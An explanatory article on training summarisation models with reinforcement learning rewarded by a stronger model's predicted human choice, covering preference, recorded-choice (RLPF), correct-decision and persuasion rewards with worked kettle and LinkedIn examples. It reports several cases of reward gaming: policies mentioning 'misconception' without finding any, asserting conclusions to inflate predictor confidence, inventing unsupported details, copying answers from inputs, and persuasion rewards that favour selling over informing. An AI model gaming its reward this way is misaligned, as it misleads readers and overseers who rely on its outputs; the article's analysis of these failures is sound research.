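# Training a summariser on a stronger model's prediction of human choice, and how the reward can be gamed

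## What it means to reward a summary for a predicted choice

Summarisation turns a long text into a short one that keeps what a reader needs. A large language model writes a summary one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. The simplest way to train the model to summarise is to have it imitate summaries that people wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020) observed that imitation treats an invented fact and an odd choice of synonym as the same sort of error, and that it copies the bad examples along with the good.

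Reinforcement learning is the usual alternative. The model generates summaries, a procedure scores them, and training raises the probability of the ones that scored well. What the model learns therefore depends on the score. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces how researchers have produced that score. Early systems counted the words that a generated text shared with a human-written reference, and models learned to produce broken sentences that scored highly. Later systems scored similarity of meaning, then fitted a model to human judgments, then replaced the human judges with other language models. The method described here belongs to that last group because its score comes from a model's prediction of what a person will choose.

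The policy is the model being trained, which here writes the summaries. The predictor is a second model, usually a stronger one, that guesses a person's choice. It is a kind of judge, the wider term for any model whose output becomes a reward. The person might be a paid rater, a customer with purchases on file, or a future reader, and is normally absent during training. The predictor's number is therefore a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for usefulness. Usefulness here means how much the summary improves what real readers know or decide. When the policy finds ways to raise the number without raising usefulness, researchers call this gaming, or reward hacking.

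### One training step

Suppose a shopping site has 200 reviews of an electric kettle. Most praise how fast it boils, but about 40 report that the lid leaks within six months. In one training step, the policy receives the reviews and generates several summaries, and the predictor gives each summary a score. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the higher-scoring summaries more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Training continues this way for many thousands of steps, moving to another product each time.

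The adjustment follows what researchers call the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here x is the set of reviews, y is a summary, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, generates y from x. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more probable. The score r minus a baseline b determines how far to move them and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. Training requires only the number r, not access to the predictor's internals, so the predictor can be a commercial model that returns only text or probabilities.

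The reward is a single number for the whole summary, so it doesn't distinguish between sentences. If a summary scores well because of one flattering sentence, the update also makes its other sentences more probable, including any false ones.

The baseline matters because a score of 0.6 means little until one knows what else the policy could have generated from the same reviews. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study of AI-generated feedback, trained a separate network to estimate the expected score. That network is often about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes the baseline from the other outputs for the same input. For a group of G summaries with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of summary i is

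$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and A_i takes the place of r − b in the gradient. (GRPO also clips each update, so that no single step moves the policy very far.) Take four kettle summaries with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.25, so the advantages come to roughly −1.2, −0.4, 0 and +1.6. Training pushes hard towards the last summary and away from the first, and leaves the third alone. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs for each question. According to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), recent pipelines often use group-based estimators of this kind in place of a separate network.

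Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when the scores in a group lie close together, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among GRPO's trade-offs. If the four scores are 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52, the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, nearly as large as before, although the scores span only 0.02. A difference that small may still be real if the scores come from a checkable fact, but if they come from a predictor, it may reflect only the predictor's sensitivity to phrasing, and the policy learns from it almost as strongly as from a large difference.

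The remaining piece is the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The full objective becomes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the price. For a single summary the charge is β times the logarithm of π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). If training has made a summary 20 times as probable as it was, that logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.05 the charge is 0.15. A rise in the predictor's score from 0.5 to 0.6 would not cover it, and a rise to 0.9 would.

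Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and to keep the summaries close to the kind of text their scoring model was trained on. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models on mathematical reasoning, drops the penalty to encourage exploration. That probably wouldn't work as well for summaries, because a correct answer to a maths problem is correct however strangely the model reaches it, while a predictor's guess about a reader can be trusted only on texts similar to those it has been checked on.

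### Four rewards that look alike

"Reward the summary for the predicted choice" can mean at least four things. In each, a model reads a summary and makes a guess about a person. They differ in whose choice is predicted and in what counts as a good result.

A shopper considering the kettle from the earlier example wants one that will last for years. Because of the leaking lids, the right decision for her is not to buy it. The example uses three short texts. The first is a glowing summary, in which reviewers love how fast the kettle boils and how good it looks. The second is a plain summary, in which the kettle boils fast and about one reviewer in five reports a leaking lid within six months. The third is a profile condensed from the reviews she has written over the years: she buys heavy, simple kitchenware, and gives five stars to things that last and one star to anything with flimsy plastic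 parts.

#### The preference reward

Here the predictor estimates which of two summaries a person would prefer. The standard mathematics is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every summary a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the glowing summary scores 1.0 and the plain one 0.2, the predicted chance that a rater picks the glowing one is σ(0.8), or about 69%. Equal scores give 50%. To obtain the scores, developers collect pairs of summaries in which a person has marked a winner y_w and a loser y_l, and fit a reward model by minimising

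$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is small when the model scores the chosen summaries well above the rejected ones. It depends only on the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

The 69% figure depends on raters skimming. A rater who went back to the 200 reviews might well make the opposite choice. The quality of a preference reward is limited by how carefully raters judge, so Stiennon and colleagues gave the people they hired detailed instructions and regular feedback.

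In the Google study, Lee and colleagues showed their largest PaLM 2 model a post and two summaries, asked which summary was better, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the model tended to favour one position, and then fitted a small reward model to the averages. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as replacing the human comparison probability with an AI proxy, which leaves open how closely the two match and how the mismatch affects the policy.

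Lee and colleagues also tried a shortcut that needs neither pairs nor a reward model. During training they prompted a model to rate each new summary from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect), took the probability P(i|y,x) that it assigned to each rating i, and computed the average

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

before rescaling it to lie between −1 and 1. If the model puts probability 0.5 on an 8, 0.3 on a 7 and 0.2 on a 4, the average is 6.9, which a linear rescaling turns into about 0.31. Averaging over the whole distribution gives a finer signal than taking the single likeliest rating would.

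Direct scoring avoids staleness. A learned reward model is trained only on summaries from before the policy's training began, and the policy soon generates text unlike them. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods, using the same small model for feedback in both. Human raters preferred the directly scored policy's summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. In direct scoring, the model is prompted to rate a summary's quality, not to predict anyone's choice, but the method belongs with the preference reward because the researchers measured the outcome by human preference.

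#### The recorded-choice reward

In this version, the person has already chosen, and the summary is about the person. The predictor sees only the summary and picks from a list what that person did next. The summariser earns a reward if the pick matches the record. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *RLPF*. A small Gemini model summarised people's histories of films watched or products reviewed, and a larger, frozen model predicted which of four items came next.

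Suppose our shopper's latest purchase was a cast-iron pan, listed alongside three other kitchen items. Given the profile of her tastes, the predictor might pick the pan 60% of the time. Given either kettle summary, it would pick the pan 25% of the time, no better than chance, because neither summary contains anything about her. The reward doesn't depend on whether the profile is pleasant to read or whether the pan was a sensible purchase.

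This reward and the preference reward give different results in practice. Wu and colleagues trained a second summariser on a language model's ratings of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Summaries from the one trained on recorded choices were 22% better on average at predicting the next choice.

#### The correct-decision reward

In this version the predictor takes in what a reader will see and outputs a probability for each decision the reader might make. The reward is the probability of the correct one:

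$$r(x,y)=\hat P(a=a^{*}\mid x,y)$$

where a is the reader's decision and a* the right one. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained on a logarithmic form of this quantity. Their texts were explanations and not summaries, meant to help people tell AI-written passages from human ones. They chose this target over preference because people often favour a plausible explanation over a useful one, and they point to an earlier experiment in which the decision aid that helped most received the worst ratings from its users.

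Someone has to supply a*, the right decision, before the formula can be used. This was easy for Shu and colleagues, who knew which passages a model had written. It is harder for the kettle, because the right decision depends on what the shopper wants, and the best available evidence might be whether similar buyers later returned theirs.

#### The persuasion reward

The last version keeps the same predictor and the same predicted decision, and changes only which decision earns the reward. It is now the one that suits whoever commissioned the text:

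$$r(x,y)=\hat P(a=\text{buy}\mid x,y)$$

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied training towards this kind of goal with simulated customers and voters. The simulated customers compared two sales pitches for one product and picked a favourite, and El and Zou trained the policy on the winners. The mechanism is the same as for the preference reward, and the same code can be used whether the question is "Which summary is better?" or "Which summary would make you buy?" The sales task belongs in this category because a pitch wins by making the product attractive. When El and Zou later brought in human participants, they asked them which description would make them more likely to buy.

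Invented but plausible numbers for the three texts show how far the rewards can diverge.

| Text | Preference score | Chance of picking the pan she bought | Predicted chance of the correct decision (not buying) | Predicted chance of a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing summary | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Plain summary | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Profile of the shopper | −2.0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

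Training on preference or on persuasion would favour the glowing summary, and training on correct decisions would favour the plain one. Training on recorded choices would favour the profile, even though it is useless as a summary of kettle reviews.

The last two columns add up to one in every row, because there are only two decisions and the seller wants the wrong one. For a different shopper, who needs a fast kettle for one summer and does not mind replacing it, buying would be correct and the two columns would be identical. On a site where most products suit most of their buyers, the correct-decision and persuasion rewards are therefore hard to tell apart in aggregate, and a policy trained to sell will look much like one trained to inform. The policies differ in the minority of cases where the reader should not buy, and a developer who tracks only average reward will not see the difference.

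None of these rewards requires a particular training algorithm. Wu and colleagues used the plain policy gradient with a learned baseline, and Shu and colleagues used GRPO with groups of eight. El and Zou's main method was simpler than either. They trained the policy to imitate whichever of the two texts most of the simulated audience chose, and discarded the other.

### Why use a stronger model

The first reason is that people are slow and expensive. Lee and colleagues trained their summariser for eight passes over roughly 117,000 Reddit posts. With one summary per post per pass, that makes more than 900,000 summaries to score. They put the cost of a human comparison at $0.67, so having people judge every summary would cost over $600,000, and training would have to stop while they read. Using a reward model already reduces this cost. The dataset behind the OpenAI study held 64,832 human comparisons,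 which would cost about $43,000 at $0.67 each. The same number of GPT-4 labels would cost under $4,000 at Lee and colleagues' estimate of $0.06 each. These are 2023 prices and exclude the cost of training annotators and setting up the labelling, but a gap of more than ten to one leaves a lot of room for error.

Larger models also agree with people more often. On pairs of summaries that human raters had judged with high confidence, the smallest PaLM 2 model matched the human choice 62.7% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. Human annotators in the underlying dataset agreed with one another 73–77% of the time. The smallest model did worse partly because it often chose by position. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, it chose the same position in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest.

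The policy can be small because it only has to write summaries. Its size also matters for running costs, since it runs every time a customer opens a product page, while the large model is needed only during training.

It is less certain how much the predictor's extra strength improves the final summaries. Human raters preferred the trained policy to its starting point 71% of the time when Lee and colleagues took their labels from the largest model, and 68% of the time when the labels came from a model no bigger than the policy. The difference was not statistically significant. Direct scoring also has a practical limit because the scoring model has to run on every summary the policy generates. To save computing, Lee and colleagues used their smallest model for this, so their results do not show what direct scoring by a much stronger model would achieve.

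Besides size, training on human judgments can make a model good at prediction. Gehrmann tested whether prompted models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could tell if a source article supported a summary. They did worse than an older model that earlier researchers had trained on human judgments of that exact question. Shu and colleagues used five small networks as their predictor, rather than a stronger model. The networks read the internal representations of a frozen copy of the policy's own starting model, and they had training that a larger model would lack, on some 21,000 decisions by real people.

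## Rewarding a summary that lets a model recover a recorded choice

A prediction about a future reader is hard to check during training because nobody has read the summary yet. If the choice is already recorded, the prediction can be checked immediately, but the summary has to describe the person who made the choice, since it was written too late to influence them.

Wu and colleagues built the simplest version of this reward. Their method, RLPF (Reinforcement Learning from Prediction Feedback), needs only a log of what people did. It doesn't require human ratings, example summaries or a specially trained reward model.

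### How RLPF works

The logs came from three public collections: MovieLens film ratings, Amazon book reviews, and Google reviews of places in New York State. Each entry is a name and a rating, such as a film title followed by 3.5.

1. The training code chooses one item at random from a person's history as the target, and takes the 50 items before it as the input.
2. The policy, a small model called Gemini 1.0 Nano-2, reads those 50 items and an instruction to summarise the person's preferences within 200 words.
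3. The predictor, a frozen copy of the larger Gemini 1.0 Pro, reads the summary but not the 50 items. It also sees four titles, the target and three others chosen at random, and picks the one it expects the person to have chosen next.
4. The summary earns 1 if the pick matches the target and 0 if it doesn't, plus an adjustment for length.
5. The policy gradient, with a KL penalty, updates the policy.

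The predictor chooses from four options because an open question would give the policy almost nothing to learn from. MovieLens holds 27,278 films and the Amazon collection almost three million books. If the predictor had to name the next title without options, it would nearly always fail, and nearly every summary would score 0. Training on each collection used batches of 64 for 15,000 steps, or about 960,000 examples, so the policy could learn even from a weak signal.

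### The length term

The full reward is

$$r(s)=\mathbb{1}[\hat y(s)=y]+w\cdot\min\big[C,\ \beta\,(L-l)\big]$$

where s is the summary, ŷ(s) the predictor's pick and y the real next item. The first term equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. In the second, l is the summary's length in tokens, L a target length, β the charge per token, C a cap on the bonus for brevity, and w a weight. Wu and colleagues set w to 1, β to 0.003 and C to 0.0001. For MovieLens they set L to 268, about the average length of the summaries before training.

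A 200-token summary is 68 tokens under the target, which would add 0.204 to the reward, but the cap limits this to 0.0001. The reward is therefore 1.0001 if the predictor picks correctly and 0.0001 if it doesn't. A 400-token summary is 132 tokens over the target and loses 0.396, so the reward is 0.604 for a correct pick and −0.396 for a wrong one.

Without the cap, an empty summary would earn 0.804 for brevity alone, nearly as much as a correct prediction. Above the target, 100 extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.3, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct pick by 30 percentage points. A policy that already succeeds 70% of the time can never gain enough accuracy to justify a 400-token summary. Even at the 512-token limit, a summary that leads to the right pick earns 0.268, more than any summary that leads to a wrong one.

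The trained MovieLens summaries averaged 198 tokens, well below the target, although the formula gives almost no extra reward for being that short. This may be because summaries vary in length, and a policy with a low average length will seldom produce one long enough to be penalised.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters to summarise LinkedIn members from their profiles, searches and job-hunting activity. A larger model then predicted from the summary whether the member had applied for a particular job. Without a length penalty, the summaries grew so quickly that the researchers stopped the run early. Asking for two or three sentences in the prompt slowed the growth but didn't stop it. A quadratic penalty of 0.00001 × (l − 150)², applied when the summary's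 length l exceeded 150 tokens, held the length at around 150. For 50 surplus tokens this penalty is 0.025, whereas RLPF's linear penalty would be 0.15. The quadratic penalty becomes the larger of the two once the surplus passes 300 tokens.

### What the summaries gained

Wu and colleagues kept the last item in each person's history out of training, then tested the trained policy on it. The table gives the percentage of correct picks from four options.

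| Input to the predictor | Amazon Books | Google Local | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 past items | 53.0 | 50.7 | 73.3 |
| Only the latest items (16, 10 and 13 of them) | 58.2 | 49.2 | 73.8 |
| Summary before training | 66.4 | 48.3 | 60.7 |
| Summary from a carefully designed prompt | 68.4 | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Summary trained on AI quality scores | 65.4 | 45.8 | 51.9 |
| Summary trained with RLPF | 70.9 | 56.0 | 71.9 |

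The headline figures are relative improvements in average accuracy. RLPF summaries beat the untrained ones by 13.4%, or about 8 percentage points (from 58.5% to 66.3%). They beat summaries trained on an AI model's direct scores of quality by 22%, or about 12 points. Part of that larger gap arose because training on direct scores lowered predictive accuracy on all three datasets, including by almost 9 points on MovieLens.

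A developer would probably care more about how the trained summary compares with two simpler alternatives. A better prompt, which asked for favourite genres, periods and example titles, recovered a good part of the gain, and RLPF led it by only 2.5 points on Amazon Books. The other alternative skips the summary and gives the predictor as many of the person's most recent items as fit in the same space. On MovieLens, the last 13 films gave 73.8%, slightly better than the trained summary's 71.9%, but the summary did clearly better on the other two collections. Across all three, the summary averaged 200 tokens against 748 for the full history, a saving that Wu and colleagues put at 73.8%.

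The full list of books helped the predictor less than even an untrained summary of it, which is odd because the list contains everything the summary was based on. Gemini 1.0 Pro apparently made poor use of a list of 50 titles, and a better predictor might need the summary less.

The policy was trained on a single question, so Wu and colleagues also tested its summaries on 19 new cases. Six used the same question with a different collection, and the other 13 used a different question, such as a person's favourite genre or the city they visit most. The trained summaries beat the untrained ones in 16 of the 19 cases and the directly scored ones in 14. Accuracy on the city question rose from 76.5% to 90.1%. A policy trained only on books raised accuracy for music purchases from 39.7% to 57.3%.

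All of those tests used the same predictor as training, Gemini 1.0 Pro, so the policy could have learned phrases that only that model responds to. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated some of the tests with another Google model, PaLM 2 S. Its accuracy on MovieLens rose from 0.578 with untrained summaries to 0.674 with trained ones, a gain of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 11.2 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. On Amazon Books, both predictors gained 4.5 points. Most of what the policy learned was therefore not specific to one model, though two models from the same company may well respond to the same phrases.

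The test at LinkedIn was harder because the summaries went into a working product. Arora and colleagues fed them to the company's click-prediction model and measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The trained summaries raised AUC from 0.743 to 0.769, while untrained summaries left it at 0.743 and 750 tokens of raw text brought it to 0.747. In a two-week experiment on live traffic, the job-search ranker that used the summaries produced 1.2% more applications than the one that used hand-built features. Job seekers saw a list of vacancies in both cases, not the summaries, so the result shows that the summaries help a ranking model but not whether a person would find them useful.

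### Where the summaries fell short

Wu and colleagues noticed that their trained summaries repeated stock phrases, such as "I am always up for a good recommendation". More seriously, some of their printed examples include details that the person's history doesn't support. One trained summary describes a viewer who enjoys films from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Japan, but the 50 films it was based on include one British film, one Japanese film, and none from France or Italy. Another summary mentions the Metropolitan Museum of Art, which is not among the person's visits.

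The reward improves a summary's accuracy only where mistakes would mislead the predictor about the options on offer. It doesn't penalise a false remark about Italian cinema unless one of the four options is an Italian film, and a correct pick reinforces the remark along with the rest of the summary.

Summaries can also lose information that doesn't help predict the next choice. When the predictor guessed a MovieLens user's age from seven ranges, its accuracy fell from 27.4% with untrained summaries to 24.6% with trained ones. Its accuracy was 34.1% with summaries trained on direct AI scoring. Rating guesses on Google Local and imitations of a person's review style on Amazon also became slightly worse.

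Wu and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare pairs of summaries for writing quality. It chose RLPF's summaries over the untrained model's in 62% to 84% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The untrained summaries were easy to beat, since they often copied out the list or recommended famous films the person had never mentioned. Against summaries from a model trained on AI quality scores, RLPF won 56% of comparisons on MovieLens and 54% on Google Local but only 39% on Amazon Books, where it lost on both factuality and readability. The model trained on quality scores had an advantage in this comparison because its training reward resembled the test. Still, anyone who wants readable book profiles has some reason to prefer that model.

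When Wu and colleagues raised the target length on MovieLens, the longer summaries generally led to better predictions, but the automatic rater gave them lower ratings.

Wu and colleagues did not involve human readers. A standard readability formula gave mixed results, with the score for Google Local falling from 47 to 23 after training (lower means harder to read), but they argue that the formula is poorly suited to this kind of text. Arora and colleagues asked twenty LinkedIn volunteers to rate summaries of themselves, and the average ratings were 4.0 out of 5 for content and 4.05 for factual accuracy. These ratings are reassuring, but the group was very small and made up of company insiders.

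### Twenty answers in place of one

Predicting one choice among four is a noisy test of a summary. An excellent summary will sometimes lead to a wrong prediction because people do unexpected things, and a useless one will lead to a correct prediction by luck at least a quarter of the time. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, Berthon and van der Schaar (2025) reduced this noise by asking the predictor many questions about the same person.

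Their people are school students. The summariser reads a student's answers to a series of questions and describes in prose what the student can and can't do. The predictor sees that description and a new question, and guesses whether the student will answer correctly. The reward is the share of correct guesses over 20 questions that the summariser has not seen:

$$R(s)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\mathbb{1}[\hat c_j(s)=c_j]$$

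where c_j records whether the student answered question j correctly and ĉ_j(s) is the predictor's guess. If a summary gives the predictor an 80% chance on each question, a reward from a single question has a standard deviation of 0.40. Averaging 20 brings it down to about 0.09, provided the errors are independent. When GRPO compares several summaries of one student, far more of the difference between their scores then comes from the summaries.

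The main training experiment used simulated students. Each had some arithmetic skills, lacked others, and held systematic misconceptions, such as failing every multiplication that involved a 9. Summaries could therefore be checked against the truth, which isn't possible with film histories. Berthon and van der Schaar trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 800 students, with the 27-billion-parameter version as the frozen predictor. For new students with three or more misconceptions, accuracy rose from 74% to 82%, compared with 77% for the much stronger GPT-4o. As judged by GPT-5, the summaries also matched the students' true state better as training went on.

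However, the summaries did not become significantly better at detecting misconceptions, which were the main reason for using prose instead of a table of scores. A mistaken rule about the number 9 affects few of the 20 questions, while overall skill in subtraction affects many, so finding the rule adds little to the reward. Berthon and van der Schaar also tried rewarding the word "misconception" itself. The policy learned to mention misconceptions, which is easier than finding them, and the share of summaries containing the word soon rose from under 80% to over 95%.

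The experiments also give evidence about which of the two models should be stronger. Accuracy was 72% to 82% when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and weaker models made the predictions, and 65% to 78% when the roles were reversed. Given a perfect description of a simulated student, GPT-4o predicted the answers with 98% accuracy. Writing the description was therefore harder than predicting from it, at least for arithmetic. This complicates the usual plan of pairing a small policy with a large predictor, although training closed much of the gap.

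### Training the predictor alongside the summariser

RLPF's predictor stays frozen. It may therefore ignore a useful detail simply because it never learned what to do with it. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, removed that limit in a method called PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization). The recorded choice there is which response from an AI assistant a particular user preferred. The summariser describes the user from past conversations and stated preferences, and a reward model scores responses in the light of that description. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the summary s of the user becomes a further input to both scores:

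$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,s)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,s)-r(x,y_2,s)\big)$$

The reward model and the summariser are then trained together. The reward model learns to predict the user's choices from the summaries it currently receives, and the summariser learns to write summaries that make the current reward model more accurate. If a user likes short answers, mentioning this helps the summariser only after the reward model has learned to favour the shorter response when a summary mentions that preference. The reward model can learn this only if some summaries already mention it.

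Nam and colleagues report that PLUS was 11% to 77% more accurate, depending on the dataset, than a standard Bradley–Terry model, which treats all users as having the same preferences. With new users and new topics, PLUS improved on the best earlier personalised method by 25%.

Training the summariser and the reward model together carries a risk that a frozen predictor avoids. As the two models adapt to each other, they can settle on a private code, in which a stock phrase stands for a group of users but means nothing to any other reader. The summaries would look like English but be useful only to that reward model. Nam and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they gave the summaries to GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, its responses with a summary beat its default responses 72% to 28%.

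The reward for a given summary also changes as the reward model learns. A rising score may mean that the summaries have improved, that the reward model has become better at recovering the choice from them, or both. To separate these effects, a developer can save a copy of the reward model at one point in training and use it to score summaries from before and after that point.

### Which wrong answers to offer

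In every version of this method, the wrong options determine what the summary has to contain. If the predictor must pick out the kettle shopper's cast-iron pan from a phone case, a garden hose and a paperback, a summary that says "buys kitchenware" is enough. If the other options are a non-stick pan, a steel pan and a ceramic dish, the summary has to mention that this shopper likes heavy, simple things that last.

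Wu and colleagues chose their wrong options at random from huge catalogues, which may be why their trained summaries stay so general. One book profile amounts to historical fiction, mysteries and thrillers, and books that are "well-written and engaging". Little more is needed to tell the right book from three others drawn at random from a list of three million. Adding options would reduce lucky guesses, from 25% with four options to 5% with twenty, but the summaries wouldn't need finer detail unless the wrong options resembled the right one.

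Options can be too hard as well. If the shopper might as easily have bought the steel pan, no summary can help, and the reward becomes noise. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) offers a way to find the useful middle. It scores each recorded choice by how much better a strong model predicts it than a weak one:

$$S=\log\frac{p_{\text{strong}}}{p_{\text{weak}}}$$

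where each p is the probability that the model gives to what the person really chose. A choice that both models predict with 95% confidence scores 0, and so does a coin-toss that both put at 50%. If the strong model reaches 80% and the weak one 50%, the score is 0.47. Training then concentrates on choices where thinking harder about the history makes a difference.

A website's own records can supply realistic wrong answers. Arora and colleagues used jobs that LinkedIn had recommended to a member and the member had skipped or only viewed. Because the recommendation system had selected these jobs for the member, they were much closer to the right answer than random vacancies. In one variant, the predictor ranked five recommended jobs, and the reward was higher the nearer the top it placed the ones the member had applied for. The researchers gave more weight to lists with mixed outcomes, because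 a good ranking can't be told from a bad one when the outcomes are nearly identical.

### Right or wrong, or how confident

A right-or-wrong reward ignores how much probability the predictor gives to the recorded choice. Suppose the predictor gives that choice 55%, 65%, 70% and 80% when it reads four different summaries of the same person. It picks correctly each time, so all four summaries score 1 and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* uses the probability itself as the reward, which gives the four summaries different scores.

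Arora and colleagues tested another graded reward, based on the difference of log-probabilities:

$$R=(2y-1)\big(\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})\big)$$

Here y is 1 if the member applied for the job and 0 if not. If the member applied, the reward is 1.39 when the predictor puts the chance at 80% and 4.60 when it puts it at 99%. Under the plain probability reward, the same increase in confidence raises the reward by only 0.19. The log version therefore strongly rewards the policy for making an already confident predictor more confident.

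Summaries trained on the log-probability reward came to focus on the member's recent applications, left out most of the profile, and began to assert the conclusion. One described a member as "highly relevant to any job description" in three fields. A judge model, whose verdicts people then checked, rated these summaries at 84.7% for accuracy and 75% for conciseness, compared with 89.5% and 94% for summaries trained on the right-or-wrong reward. Arora and colleagues explain that the policy favours decisive facts and neglects subtler ones that would barely change the log-probability.

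They clipped the reward to between −4 and 6 to guard against extreme values, and this may have contributed. Half of their training examples were applications, so a summary that made the predictor certain of "yes" would receive 6 on those and −4 on the rest, an average of +1. A summary that left the predictor undecided would receive 0. The reward therefore favoured certainty even when it was right only half the time. Symmetrical limits would remove this particular incentive, and a plain probability reward would not create it.

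### Keeping the answer out of the input

A summariser can earn the reward by copying the answer from its input. The simplest case is a target that already appears in the history. Wu and colleagues took the input only from before the target, but people repeat their choices. One of the Google histories in the paper lists Dunkin' on Staten Island three times. If the next review is of Dunkin' again, a summary that copies place names will recover it without any insight into the person. Whether that counts as cheating depends on the use, but the score then measures copying. Dropping targets that already occur in the input prevents this.

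Profiles can also leak the recorded choice, though less visibly. A job seeker may update her headline after getting a job, which reveals the application that the predictor is meant to guess. Arora and colleagues therefore recorded every field as it stood when the person acted, and tested on the two weeks that followed the training month. The general formula of the Language Bottleneck framework allows another leak, because a developer can choose to reward the summariser for reconstructing answers it has just read. The summariser could then earn the reward by copying those answers. Berthon and van der Schaar scored only unseen questions in their training run.

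A summariser that can't see the recorded choice may still guess it. Without a rule on format, the LinkedIn policy began to add a ranked list of jobs the member would probably want. The answer hadn't leaked, and the list may even have been useful, but predicting choices was meant to be the predictor's role, and nobody could verify the guesses for every member. Because the lists always appeared in a new paragraph, the researchers gave a reward of −1 to any summary longer than one paragraph. This rule would stop working if the policy learned to put the list in the first paragraph.

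### One kind of question or several

Wu and colleagues trained a separate MovieLens policy on each of three questions and tested each policy on all three. The figures are relative changes from the untrained summaries.

| Trained to predict | Next film | Favourite genre | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next film | +18.5% | +5.7% | +3.1% |
| Favourite genre | −7.4% | +24.6% | +1.8% |
| Rating | −2.8% | +7.4% | +8.0% |

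Each policy did best on the question it was trained on. Only training on the next film improved results on all three questions, presumably because a next choice depends on both lasting tastes and recent habits, while a favourite genre depends on lasting tastes alone. It is sensible to base the reward on the question a product needs answered if the summary serves only that product, and on the broadest question available, or a mixture of questions, if the summary is a general profile. The RLPF formula allows a mixture by adding the rewards together.

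LinkedIn's results are consistent with this. The summariser trained on yes-or-no predictions raised the click model's AUC to 0.769, compared with 0.749 for the one trained on ranking. Arora and colleagues suspect that yes-or-no training did better because the click model had itself been trained on yes-or-no outcomes.

### The blank-summary baseline

If a predictor picks the right item from four 60% of the time with a summary and 45% of the time with the summary left blank, the summary adds only 15 percentage points. Comparing the 60% with chance, which is 25%, would overstate the summary's contribution as 35 points. The predictor may beat chance without a summary because the real choice is often the best-known title on the list.

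The choice of baseline can make training look better or worse. If a blank summary scores 45%, and real summaries score 54% before training and 60% after, the usual calculation gives an improvement of 11%. When the blank's score is subtracted first, the summary's contribution rises from 9 points to 15, an increase of two thirds.

A predictor can score well even with a blank summary. In the two datasets of real students' answers that Berthon and van der Schaar used, 68% and 85% of the answers were correct, so a predictor that always guessed "correct" would reach those accuracies without reading anything. With GPT-5 as both summariser and predictor, and no training, accuracy was 68% and 76%. Fine-tuning a smaller predictor on GPT-5's summaries brought it to 70% and 83%, which is two points above always guessing "correct" on the first dataset and two points below it on the second. The fine-tuned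 predictor's AUC was 0.73 and 0.76, where 0.5 is chance, so it could to some extent tell which answers were more likely to be correct. But some questions are harder for everyone, and a predictor can often see that from the question, so the AUC should also be compared with that of a run using blank summaries.

RLPF's results table doesn't include the score for a blank summary. That score is likely to be high because the wrong options are random, and a film that somebody watched is usually better known than one picked at random from 27,278. The 8-point gain over untrained summaries still holds, since both kinds were tested on the same options, but we don't know how much of the 66% score depends on having a summary at all. PLUS does include such a comparison. Its 11% to 77% improvements are measured against the standard Bradley–Terry model, which is in effect a trained predictor with no summary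 of the user.

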